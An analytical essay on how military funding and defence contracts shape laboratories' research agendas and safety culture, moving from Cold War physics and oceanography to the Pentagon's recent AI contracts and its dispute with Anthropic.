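# How defence partnerships change the research priorities and safety culture of laboratories

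## Defence partnerships, safety culture and the problem of cause

A defence partnership is any lasting arrangement in which a military funds, buys from or works jointly with a research organisation. American science has had such partnerships since the Second World War. They supplied nearly all the money for academic physics research around 1950, and since 2025 they have tied the country's leading AI companies to the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. People have long disagreed about how these partnerships affect laboratories. A laboratory with a military partner may study different things, publish less, listen less to objections from its staff, or drop limits it had promised to keep. Because it might also do these things for reasons that have little to do with the military, much of the dispute is about whether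 the partnership caused them.

### Forms of partnership

The loosest form of partnership is the research grant. A military agency announces the subjects it wants to fund, scientists propose projects, and the winners work in their own laboratories and usually publish what they find. The agency has a say in which proposals get money and whether the money continues, but little say in the daily work.

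A contract laboratory is an institution that exists to work on the military's problems, often under a university's management. The essay *Science policy and the Cold War*, drawing on Stuart Leslie's 1993 history of research at MIT and Stanford, gives as examples MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for air defence, and Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, for electronic communications and countermeasures. The military sets a contract laboratory's mission. Where the work is classified, meaning the law restricts it to people with government clearance, the military also has a say in who may join and what they may publish.

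A company with a prototype agreement builds trial versions of a tool for the military. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announced four such awards on 14 July 2025, to Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), each worth up to $200 million. The military chooses the problems. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on contract papers that also allow the military to give the companies test data and briefings to inform what they develop and release, so it can influence the product as well.

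The closest form of partnership is deployment on classified networks with company engineers present. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one such deal, which lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI runs them in the cloud, controls the "safety stack" (the filters and monitoring software around a model) and sends engineers with clearances to help. The amended contract that The Intercept obtained allows those engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The military now has a say in how the models are used, which OpenAI staff may see those uses, and what those staff may tell anyone else. OpenAI maintains that the same arrangement lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its limits. That may be true, but the government blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight" before releasing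 the contract, and outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

This order, from grant to embedded engineer, reflects how closely the two sides work together, not how badly the laboratory needs the money. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) puts the military's share of funds for academic physics research at 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954. An American physicist who disliked the terms of a grant in 1954 had almost nowhere else to apply. Google, by contrast, could lose a $200 million award with little effect on its finances.

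### Safety culture

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986, published later that year. Others quickly took up the phrase and used it loosely. INSAG's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensures safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". Outside nuclear power, safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide whether safety concerns get attention and resources when they conflict with other goals. The conflict is essential to the idea, because any laboratory will attend to safety when it doesn't have to give anything up to do so.

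A safety culture is different from a set of written safety rules, as Chernobyl shows. The Soviet account of 1986 put almost all the blame on the operators. INSAG reviewed the evidence in a second report for the IAEA in 1992 and found that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, they had the chief engineer's approval to switch off the emergency core cooling system for a test, and INSAG believed that the switch-off played no part in the accident. It still counted this as a sign of poor safety culture, because the staff left the system off for longer than necessary, with the reactor running at half power, and seem to have thought little of it. Soviet regulations also contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody enforced them.

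The safety record, meaning the tally of accidents and near misses, is also distinct from safety culture. INSAG expected a plant's performance to reflect its culture only in the long term. In 1983 staff at Ignalina, another Soviet plant, discovered that the control rods could add to the nuclear reaction when operators inserted them to stop it. Nobody corrected the fault, which was probably decisive at Chernobyl three years later. Accident figures alone would have given little reason to worry in the meantime. For an AI laboratory the record is an even poorer guide, because the accidents that people fear most are rare and those on a classified network may never become public.

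An obvious objection to the concept of safety culture is that it is circular. INSAG coined the term while explaining a disaster, and if the disaster is the proof that the culture was bad, then bad culture doesn't explain the disaster. INSAG's answer was to list signs that could be checked beforehand: whether staff follow procedures when a quicker way exists, whether attitude to safety counts in promotions, and whether incentives reward output alone. These signs avoid the circularity, but INSAG meant the list for self-examination and expected every organisation to insist that it did all this already.

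### What a partnership may change

The questions INSAG wrote for research organisations fit the concerns about defence work well. A partnership may change a laboratory's agenda, or what it studies, and INSAG asked whether the research needed to solve safety problems gets done in time. It may change disclosure, or what the laboratory tells outsiders, and INSAG looked for a policy of regular publication in refereed journals. It may change dissent, or the ways in which staff can object, and INSAG asked where a researcher could appeal if a first warning had no effect. Finally, it may change the laboratory's safety commitments, the limits or duties it has publicly said it will observe. The nearest nuclear counterpart is the policy statement of a plant's operator, which should put safety above production schedules when the two conflict.

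A laboratory's research priorities and safety culture can change separately and in either direction. A laboratory could keep every published limit while its researchers gradually shift to working on a military customer's problems, and a military customer could insist on more testing than a commercial one would.

The 1992 review blamed a regulatory regime too weak to counter the pressure for production. In the Soviet nuclear industry, that pressure came from the same state that did the regulating. A laboratory with a military customer is in a similar position, because the government that wants the product also writes the rules for it.

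### From the Manhattan Project to the AI contracts

The Second World War set the pattern for defence partnerships. The Manhattan Project employed thousands of scientists and engineers on the atomic bomb, while others worked on radar, computing and codes. In 1946 Congress created the Office of Naval Research, which continued military funding of university science in peacetime, and new contract laboratories followed as the Cold War set in. The Vietnam War turned many students against the arrangement. *Science policy and the Cold War* recounts how protests at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere eventually led many universities to end classified research on campus.

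A similar quarrel began in the AI industry over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, which Google agreed to leave in 2018 after employees protested. For some years afterwards Google ruled out work on weapons, and OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use. OpenAI dropped its ban in 2024 and Google dropped its own in 2025, according to The Intercept. The four prototype agreements followed in July 2025.

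Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates of the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts, which allows the military every lawful use without further limits from the supplier. Anthropic wanted to keep its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, and refused on 26 February. OpenAI reached its agreement the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic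 by October* (2026) quoted the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, as saying in September that about 90% of the move away from Anthropic was complete.

Anthropic went to court after the Pentagon designated it a risk under two different laws, and the courts have so far split. A federal judge overturned one designation in August. On 25 September, an appeals panel in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and on 20 November Morse judged that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

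### The problem of cause

If a laboratory signs a defence contract and publishes less safety research a year later, the contract is one possible cause among several. Competition may have made every laboratory more secretive that year, whether or not it had signed a defence contract. The laboratory may have tripled its sales staff while its safety team stayed the same size, making safety a smaller share of its work. A new government may have changed what all companies think it prudent to say. Or the laboratory may already have been changing, and signed the contract as a result.

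The dropped bans on military use show how hard it is to establish cause. OpenAI and Google dropped theirs before the prototype agreements of July 2025, so the agreements cannot have directly caused the change. But a company may drop a ban because it hopes to win contracts, and the dates alone cannot show whether that happened here.

Kaiser's work on physics teaching is a good example of how to test a claim about cause. In the 1930s American courses in quantum mechanics spent time on what the theory meant, but by the 1950s many simply taught students to calculate. Kaiser found that class size fitted this change much better than military funding did. Military sponsors might be expected to want people who can calculate, but he found no link between how a department taught the subject and where its students found jobs. In the mid-1950s, graduate courses that kept the philosophy averaged about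 13 students and gave about 13% of their material to questions of interpretation, while courses that had dropped it averaged about 39 students and gave it under 3%. Canada and Britain, where enrolment grew much as it did in the United States, used similar textbooks. In western Europe, where enrolments put little pressure on teachers after the war, textbooks kept their long philosophical sections.

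This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that employers demand a certain kind of physicist and departments supply it. It is weaker evidence against military influence in general, because the Cold War had helped to fill those classrooms. Kaiser quotes a physicist who in 1950 called scientific manpower a "war commodity", to be "stockpiled" and "rationed". Kaiser criticises Paul Forman, the historian best known for arguing that military money redirected American physics, for moving directly from funding to ideas and leaving out the institutions in between. If military money affects research through enrolments, hiring or buildings, a comparison that holds those constant will miss its effect.

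For the AI companies, the most direct comparison is between the same laboratory before and after it signs a defence agreement. Its history and much of its staff stay the same, which removes many rival explanations. But the comparison needs records from well before the signing, because a laboratory may start changing in anticipation of the agreement. It also cannot rule out the effects of other events around the same time, and there were many in early 2026.

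Comparing signers with non-signers accounts better for competition and national politics, which affect both, but non-signers are hard to find. American physics in 1954 had almost none, so a historian has to look to other countries. In AI the obvious candidate is Anthropic, but it is a poor control because it signed a prototype agreement in July 2025, as its rivals did, and refused only the later terms, after which the government excluded it. If its safety work changed after March 2026, the reason might be its freedom from the Pentagon or the effects of the exclusion. Companies also differ in whatever led one to refuse and the others to sign, and there are too few of them for those differences to average out.

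A third possibility is to compare a team that works for the military with one in the same organisation that does not. Both have the same chief executive, market and government. But the military work can also affect the other team. If a contract changes what the chief executive rewards, both teams change together and comparing them will not reveal the effect. People also choose their teams, and those most likely to object may never join the military one.

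All of these comparisons depend on facts from inside the laboratory, which become harder to get as the partnership grows closer. The documents that The Intercept obtained include a fully redacted oversight section for OpenAI and none for Google or xAI. The government had not yet handed over Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks, so this may not reflect a real difference between the companies.

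## Whether military money redirects research or only enlarges it

A defence contract can shrink the safety team's share of a laboratory through dilution or displacement. Dilution happens when other work grows without taking anything from the safety team. Suppose that 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers work on safety, and a contract pays for 50 new people, all on military work. The safety team's share falls from 20% to about 13%. Displacement is the movement of people or money from existing work to the funder's work. If the same laboratory instead hires no one and moves 10 people from safety to the contract, the safety team loses half its people and its share falls to 10%.

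An outsider who knows only the shares, 13% in one case and 10% in the other, can hardly tell the cases apart, because dilution alone would also bring the share down to 10% if 100 new people arrived instead of 50. The number of people on safety distinguishes the two cases. But dilution can still do harm if the need for safety work grows with the laboratory. Before the contract there were four other researchers for every one on safety, and after the 50 arrive there are six and a half. The number also doesn't show what the laboratory would have done without the contract. If it had been about to hire 10 more safety researchers and dropped the plan to make room for military work, the contract left it with 10 fewer than it would have had, although no existing researcher was reassigned.

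Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether Cold War military money redirected American science or only enlarged it. Much of their disagreement is about what would have happened without the money.

### Forman's argument

Paul Forman argued in *Behind quantum electronics*, a 1987 article on American physics between 1940 and 1960, that military money redirected research. His premises were that the military paid for nearly all academic physics research, that its needs determined which problems physicists studied, and that physicists came to see those problems as their own.

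The premise about money is the best supported. Forman's military shares of 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954 are for "basic" research, meaning open-ended work with no device in view. Total funding for such research grew 25-fold in about fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. The military share rose between 1949 and 1954 even though Congress created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950. The percentages depend on what counts as military. As Kaiser (2020) explains, they include the Atomic Energy Commission, which was formally a civilian agency but ran the nuclear weapons complex. The Commission also paid for most of the big particle accelerators, so a physicist studying exotic particles out of curiosity counts as military-funded.

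It is harder to show that military needs determined which problems researchers studied, though there are good individual examples. In the late 1950s the Office of Naval Research asked the physicist Charles Townes to organise a conference on the technological uses of quantum resonances, because its scientists believed that these techniques were revolutionising microwave technology. According to an article in Physics Today, the name the organisers chose, "Quantum Electronics", underlined the subject's place between physics and engineering. The historian Benjamin Wilson argues, according to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, that nonlinear optics, the study of how materials respond to very intense light, grew out of the prospect of shooting down missiles with lasers. But the same piece reports that half of the Office's research money went to nonmilitary research, most of it in universities,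 which suggests that the agency did not pick every problem for its use in war.

The argument therefore depends heavily on its premise about what physicists believed. They wrote their own proposals, so military needs could determine which problems were studied only if physicists wanted to propose suitable ones. Forman thought that they did, and that they deceived themselves about it. In his words, they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had". But some physicists were open about the connection. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that for fifteen years a high proportion of American physicists' working hours had been related in some way to national security. That is good evidence of how much military work there was, but physicists who wrote this were not deceiving themselves about whom they worked for.

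Forman's argument also has a logical problem. If he treats a physicist's statement that she chose her problem freely only as a sign of how deep the influence went, no testimony could count against him. He needs evidence about what physicists would have studied if someone else had funded them.

### Kevles's reply

Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, agreed in *Cold war and hot physics* that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957 and that the Korean War raised their spending permanently. But he held that physics flourished under them. Particle physics grew along with the branches directly related to national security, such as microelectronics, and physics as a whole became more diverse. He thought scientists largely kept their intellectual autonomy and also gained influence over the government. A science advisory committee set up in 1951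 gave them access to the White House, and through it they helped to speed up the missile programme.

Forman and Kevles can both be right about a good deal, because a subject can gain money while its share of the budget falls. If the total budget grows 25-fold, a speciality that drops from half of the funding to a tenth still receives five times as much as before. In the terms of the invented laboratory, this would be heavy dilution with no displacement of money. The same reasoning does not apply to people, because nobody can train 25 times as many physicists in fifteen years.

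Forman and Kevles disagree because each has a different comparison in mind. Forman called the effects of military funding on research agendas "distorting", a word historians still argue sharply about, according to an essay in Berfrois. To justify it, he would have to show that physicists with similar sums from a civilian patron would have studied different things. Kevles would have to show that they would have studied much the same things, or at least that subjects of no military interest did better than they would have on the smaller budget a civilian patron might have offered. This second test is much easier to pass, because American physics was poor before the war and almost any subject did better afterwards. Forman's comparison remains hypothetical, because a rich American physics with civilian patrons never existed.

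Particle accelerators show why this choice matters. In 1948, Kaiser recounts, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers told it that science required only one accelerator in a new, more powerful class. The Commission built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale. A 1951 memo put the number to build at one for every five physicists eager to use them, as long as the international situation stayed roughly the same. By 1953, 75% of the physicists who finished doctorates with the Commission's support were taking jobs with it. The experiments had little to do with weapons, which fits Kevles's account. But the field was as large as it was partly because the government wanted a reserve of nuclear physicists, and a civilian patron would not have had that reason to build the second machine.

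Gravity research supports Kevles's view better. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) describes how military agencies paid for highly speculative work by Dicke's group at Princeton. The group often took up a new direction without prior approval and reported the results afterwards. The agencies may have reasoned that the work was cheap and harmless, might one day be useful, and kept them in touch with people whose advice they might want. This funding ended after the Mansfield Amendment of 1970, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. The group's last paper to acknowledge Navy support appeared in 1972.

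Brueckner, a physicist who had consulted on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, saw things more as Forman later did. *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023) records a lecture in which he argued that massive support for military research was pulling people away from fundamental problems and making school teaching less attractive as a career. He also wanted the government to transfer research funds from the defence agencies to the National Science Foundation. Brueckner was then working at a defence research institute, so he was arguing against his own side's interest. His claim is about displacement across the whole labour market, where a laboratory that expands by hiring draws people from elsewhere even if it displaces none of its own staff.

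More recent historians have tended to side with Kevles on at least one point. In their *Introduction* to a collection on Cold War science, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) concluded that neither the source nor the amount of the new money determined what researchers found. One of their examples is a military-funded study of Soviet refugees, which found the Soviet system more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This suggests that researchers answered honestly, but it doesn't rebut Forman's claim about the questions they worked on, because a patron who wants to know how stable the Soviet Union is has already chosen the subject.

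### MIT and Stanford

Stuart Leslie's history of the two universities most closely tied to the military supplies some of the institutional detail that Kaiser found missing from Forman's argument. *Science policy and the Cold War* summarises Leslie's account of how the new military laboratories took in tens of millions of dollars and thousands of scientists and graduate students, and concentrated on radio, computing, materials, aviation and weapons. Leslie argued that the military's technologies defined what a generation of scientists and engineers studied and built, and where they worked. MIT's engineering programmes gained greatly, both financially and intellectually, but even some of the people who benefited most came to worry that the needs of the national security state had shaped how MIT taught engineering.

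Leslie's findings matter because courses and laboratory buildings last longer than grants. A department that has spent fifteen years training people for missile and radar work will keep doing so for a while after the money stops. Funding could plausibly change what researchers find interesting in this way, without anyone giving an order.

The findings are weaker as evidence about American science in general, because Leslie studied two places where military influence was likely to be strongest, and much of his evidence is about engineering. Engineers usually work on some customer's practical problem, so their military work is better compared with work for another customer, perhaps a civilian industry, than with research driven by curiosity. According to the essay on Leslie's book, he warns that research went in directions that a more traditional university would not have chosen. That is probably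 true, but such a university would not have had the money either.

### The Navy and the ocean

Oceanography allows a clearer test than physics. Before the Second World War, American oceanographers were few and short of money, and mostly worked in shallow coastal waters. The Navy then became their patron, and for several decades it was the only large one. Its money plainly enlarged the field. But the Navy cared far more about some parts of oceanography than others, so a historian can compare favoured and neglected parts that had the same patron and were often studied in the same institution.

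Naomi Oreskes did this in *Science on a Mission* (2021), using the archives of the main American oceanographic institutions. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in their review of *Science on a Mission*, sort her cases into six kinds of influence that a dominant funder can have:

- which research questions scientists put first;
- how they think about the thing they study;
- who may see the data, as when the Navy classified measurements of the seafloor;
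- which instruments they build and how they use them;
- which policies they argue for;
- how they describe their own aims afterwards.

On policies, the book's example is an administrator at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts who promoted burying nuclear waste under the seabed and dismissed evidence that it might be unsafe. If he had succeeded, the government would presumably have funded his research. This shows dependence on a funder well, but critics of the book have pointed out that the military wasn't paying for that work.

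Research on the thermocline is the best example of the Navy changing how scientists thought. The thermocline is the layer of the ocean where the temperature drops quickly between the warm surface and the cold deep water. Because it interfered with sonar, the Navy paid oceanographers to study it. They worked out that differences in density, together with the Earth's rotation, drive deep currents, which create the thermocline. Oreskes argues that the Navy drew attention to something that "just about everyone else had ignored". The Navy's money redirected research in this case, but it is hard to see who was harmed, and changing a laboratory's agenda does not necessarily make its science worse.

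Marine biologists were less fortunate. In 1965 Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin*, a small crewed submarine that the Navy had paid for and Woods Hole operated, to study giant squid. The Navy had other priorities, and Japanese scientists took the first underwater photographs of a live giant squid only in 2004, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. This case alone proves little, because *Alvin* would not have existed without the Navy and every funder turns down good ideas.

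The neglect of underwater noise is more serious. After the Cold War, oceanographers proposed to measure the warming of the sea by sending loud pulses of sound across oceans and timing their arrival. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm marine mammals. The oceanographers had not expected this and had little evidence to answer with. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes this to decades of concentrating on the physics of the ocean, with the Navy's encouragement and few ties to biologists. Watkins and Ohnesorge note that the lack of interest in marine biology also discouraged research into the harm the Navy's own technology did to marine life.

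A funder has little reason to pay for research that may count against its own equipment, and when it is the only funder, nobody else is likely to do the work. This should worry a laboratory with a safety team, because research can be neglected in this way even if nobody cuts anything. The neglect of underwater noise looks like dilution, since none of these accounts describes the Navy taking money or posts away from biologists, yet the gap in knowledge lasted for decades. The Office of Naval Research did eventually pay for several independent studies of sound and marine mammals.

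A group of Woods Hole scientists led by Henry Stommel and Bill von Arx complained of something closer to displacement, in the episode that Oreskes calls the "Palace Revolt". They thought that the Navy had too much influence over the institution's priorities and that Woods Hole was drifting away from the basic science it was founded to do. Paul Fye, the director, made a similar point in a 1959 letter to the National Science Foundation. He called the Navy's support generous and, for physical oceanography, free of restrictions on specific research. But he said it didn't cover enough ship time, so scientists had to attach their expeditions to military projects, which had always influenced the direction of the research to some degree. Fye was asking the Foundation for money, which gave him a reason to stress the problem. His account is still more useful than a general complaint, because it explains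 how a shortage of ship time could constrain researchers even when their funding came without formal restrictions.

A former manager at the Office of Naval Research, who had also worked down the hallway from Stommel and von Arx, wrote a hostile review of Oreskes's book. He said that, to his knowledge, nobody in the military ever told either man what to do. The Office told its managers to find the best people, fund them without fuss and leave them to work. He accused Oreskes of picking out a few dissenters and of treating basic and applied research as opposites, when research that seeks to understand the ocean can also be useful to the Navy. He recalled that when the law began to require a military purpose in the early 1970s, officials at the Office made one up for his research after they had agreed to fund it.

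Oreskes had anticipated part of this by arguing that the Office had a legal duty to serve the Navy's mission, and that officials who really ignored relevance would have been misusing public money. The reviewer replied that no agency can fund everything, so the Navy chose broad areas, such as physical oceanography and geophysics, and left the rest to the scientists. But the reviewer thereby concedes the main point, because the field as a whole could have tilted away from biology even if every physical oceanographer in the country was free to follow his curiosity. Kevles's evidence of autonomy has the same limit. It shows how little the military interfered with people it had already chosen to fund, but not how it chose them.

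The history of *Alvin* raises a different problem, which is how far to trust what scientists say about their own motives. In the usual version, oceanographers wanted the submarine to look for hot springs on the seafloor, and their curiosity led to the discovery of whole ecosystems that live without sunlight. Oreskes found that the Navy had wanted it for salvage and for work on underwater sound, that it spent its first three years on such missions, and that oceanographers at first showed little interest in using it. She called it "a solution in search of a problem". Scientists used to joke that they painted their projects blue, meaning that they invented a naval purpose to get money. Oreskes thinks they more often painted them white, by leaving out the military purpose when they told the story later. The hostile reviewer's simpler explanation was that those histories were about the scientific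 dives and so left out the others.

He may be right about *Alvin*. Still, asking scientists whether military money changed their work is a risky way to settle the question, because they might be painting white. Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that philosophers often want scientists to be open about the values behind their research, but that this openness helps little if dependence on a single funder also changes what scientists say, or believe, about those values. Records made at the time, such as budgets, dive logs and rejected proposals, are safer evidence.

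### What the economic studies measure

Economists avoid relying on testimony by measuring spending. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, asked whether government money for research and development (R&D) replaces what companies would have spent anyway. They found that, on average, a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D, an effect economists call crowding in. In an industry that receives $100 million a year from the government and spends $200 million of its own, another $10 million from the government would bring in about $10 million to $12 million of private money.

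Governments may give more to industries that are already growing, so a simple correlation could not have shown this. Moretti and colleagues used data on industries across the OECD and individual firms in France, and related private R&D spending to government R&D spending in earlier years. To isolate the effect of the government's money, they used predicted changes in defence R&D. Defence budgets rise and fall largely because of wars and politics, so these changes should have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. The method fails if whatever raises defence budgets also leads companies to invest for other reasons, such as expecting to sell more weapons.

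This is fairly strong evidence that military money enlarges research, and against the idea that defence R&D merely replaces private R&D in the same industry. But it doesn't tell us much about redirection. If companies put their extra money into subjects the military already funds, crowding in makes the change of direction larger. A firm's total spending can also rise after it has moved half its safety team to a defence contract.

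There is less evidence on whether military money redirects research. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) examines patenting after sudden increases in military spending. In the countries that produce the most green technology, total patents seemed to rise while patents related to climate change seemed to suffer. In a smaller group of NATO countries, innovation in general seemed to suffer. The paper calls its estimates quite noisy and asks for further research, and the results are too unstable to rely on heavily.

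Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, used the wording of proposals to measure the direction of research. They scored 17,952 Estonian funding records from 2000 to 2019 by how closely each one's vocabulary resembled that of research related to war and crises, compared with other research from the same fields and years. After war broke out in eastern Ukraine in 2014, the language of Estonian projects moved towards "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications, but did not become more openly warlike. The shift was strongest in computer science, energy and engineering.

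A search for military words would have missed this shift, so the titles of a laboratory's papers may be a poor guide to its agenda. But the study is more about the threat of war than about military money, because its records cover all kinds of funders, including civilian ones. It also has no comparison country far from Russia, and other things changed in computing and energy research after 2014. Researchers may have changed how they described their work more than the work itself. Gao and Ding doubt this because projects did not adopt openly military terms, but applicants who want to look useful in a crisis have good reason to write about resilience and technology rather than war.

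### What carries over to AI companies

Forman's premise about money does not hold for the leading AI companies. According to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), the Pentagon no longer sets the direction of technology. Since the early 1990s, its spending on technological R&D has grown by 10%, while commercial industry's has grown by 200%. Several American and Chinese companies each spend more per year on AI research than the US government spends on research in all of mathematics and computer science. AI companies usually build a general-purpose system for commercial customers and let the military adapt it later.

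A funder in this position cannot redirect a whole field as the Navy did with oceanography. The military can still affect research inside a single company, because few people know how to adapt and test these systems. If the company hires new staff for a defence contract, its safety team at worst becomes a smaller share of the workforce. If it reassigns people who would have tested its next model, the contract displaces safety work, even if total research spending rises. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know how many people and how much computing power the safety team had before and after the contract, and which projects it dropped or never started.

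## How grant calls and contract terms set a laboratory's agenda

A funder can change what a laboratory works on without telling any researcher what to do. Suppose a hypothetical university group studies why image-recognition software fails when a picture changes slightly. A military agency calls for proposals on recognising vehicles from the air, and the group, which needs money, offers to study failures in aerial pictures. The agency tests proposals for relevance, so the group adds a page on how the work would help a drone operator. The contract sets a milestone of 90% accuracy on the agency's own pictures within a year, and the students spend the year raising accuracy instead of explaining failures. The deliverables include working software, so the group hires a programmer instead of a theorist. By the time the grant comes up for renewal, the group has a large collection of aerial pictures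 and staff who know how to use them, and its next proposal is also about vehicles.

The research group agreed to every step and could truthfully report that nobody had interfered. The grant call and its relevance test affect which research begins, milestones and deliverables affect how researchers carry it out, and renewal affects which research continues.

### The Mansfield Amendment

The best-documented test of relevance is the Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), named after Mike Mansfield, then the Senate majority leader. Its test of a "direct and apparent relationship" applied to the Pentagon's research funds for fiscal year 1970. Dicke's gravity group at Princeton lost its military funding after the amendment.

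*Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a June 1970 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes how the Pentagon applied the law. Every project manager had to state in writing what the research was for and which military function it served. Nobody defined the law's phrase "direct and apparent", and one official told the auditors that nobody should, because it was a matter for individual judgement. Reviewers disagreed. Army headquarters reversed 14 of 28 rejections by its field offices. The Navy's first reviewers rejected 5 of 200 projects in general physics, and its final reviewers rejected 47.

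The Army, Navy and Air Force rejected 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Only 220 of these had funding for 1970, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2% of that year's research funds. The sum understates the effect, because the services usually paid for projects a year at a time and would probably have continued many of them. The Navy dropped a 14-year project on preventing tooth decay, on the grounds that most sailors did not stay in the service long enough for it to matter.

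The usual reasons for rejection were that the problem was not unique to the military, that a civilian agency was responsible for it, or that the research was too far from any application. The Air Force even rejected flight-safety studies of collisions between birds and aircraft. A strict test of relevance makes general safety research harder to fund, because a hazard that everyone faces is not unique to the military. A funder that applied such a test to an AI laboratory would pay for research on the failures of a targeting tool more readily than for research on failures common to all AI models.

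The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which paid for most American research on AI, rejected none of its projects. GAO found that ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the three military services and used fewer levels of review. The auditors questioned several of ARPA's projects, including nearly $9.6 million for computer tools for behavioural science, which seemed to them more suited to the National Science Foundation.

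AI was also easier to defend than nuclear physics. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, describes how ARPA's computing office, founded in 1962, turned a few small AI projects into a large field centred on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the office, argued in 1964 that AI was a key to advanced military command and control systems. This gave AI an official military purpose five years before the law required one, but Licklider did not hold researchers to it closely. At MIT, Project MAC developed ways for many people to share a computer, and about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget went to AI with few specific objectives.

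According to the National Research Council, leading AI researchers could regard their work as "essentially unfettered by immediate applications" for the first 10 to 15 years of ARPA's funding. That period ended between 1972 and 1977, at least two years after a review in which ARPA rejected nothing, so the amendment did not end open-ended AI research immediately. It may have had a delayed effect, since a manager who must write down a military purpose for every project will find the open-ended ones harder to defend at each renewal. But the Council also concluded that ARPA's turn to applied research both reflected changes in AI and helped to cause them, so the amendment was probably one influence among several.

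In 1970 Physics Today, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, reported that campus scientists who kept their funding feared that if they told the Pentagon their work was militarily relevant, they might have to explain to militant students why they had always called it "pure". Other scientists welcomed the prospect of less military influence in universities.

The written statements are poor evidence of what the research was for, as the made-up purpose in the case of Oreskes's hostile reviewer shows. Congress later relaxed the test so much that almost any computing research could pass it. According to the notes in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), by 1988 the law required only that the research have, in the defence secretary's opinion, a "potential relationship" to a military function.

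### Strategic Computing

In the 1980s DARPA tied AI research to military use far more tightly than the amendment had. DARPA's *Strategic computing*, the plan for a new research programme, promised a generation of "machine-intelligence technology" for critical problems in defence. The programme aimed to build a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles around an aircraft carrier. Managers could work backwards from these products to the research. The vehicle needed machine vision, the pilot's assistant had to understand speech, and all three needed faster computers.

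When a contract names a product, it changes what counts as success. A vision researcher with an open-ended grant can report that a method failed for an interesting reason, but for one who works on the vehicle, the same failure means that the vehicle leaves the road. The Stanford Research Institute had a similar experience earlier with Shakey, a mobile robot it began to develop in the 1960s. Shakey required a good deal of basic research on planning, language and vision, and some of the results have lasted. The National Research Council recounts that the institute's AI programme was still substantially criticised when the funder's expectations changed.

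Shakey also supports the opposite view, that concrete goals help basic research. Building a robot required the institute to solve problems in several fields at once, whereas researchers who choose their own problems can avoid the difficult parts. A product probably harms a research agenda most when it comes with a deadline, because the team then has a reason to drop any work it doesn't need for the next demonstration.

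### What the Pentagon's calls ask for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied the wording of the Pentagon's more recent calls for proposals. From 46,175 calls on the US government's grants website, they kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon and discarded files that were not PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They made these searchable, matched titles that differed by only a few characters to find recurring programmes, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. The software helped them choose which documents to read and interpret. They did not try to measure how common each kind of language was.

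One study concentrated on three recurring programmes that the Pentagon classes as basic research. One of them, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, pays university scientists for what the 2024 call described as "blue sky" research. The same call required the research to be related to "long-term national security needs", and listed new military capabilities and students trained for the defence workforce among the programme's aims. In another call for basic research, the Army Research Office suggested that work on laser sensing could help aim artillery.

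In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic covered research on keeping soldiers mentally effective without sleep, and on brain-machine links that would help people recover from brain injuries. In later years the topic was mostly about AI, and the links were now meant to connect soldiers with AI systems. A neuroscientist who wanted to help injured soldiers could still apply, but her proposal would have fitted each new call less well.

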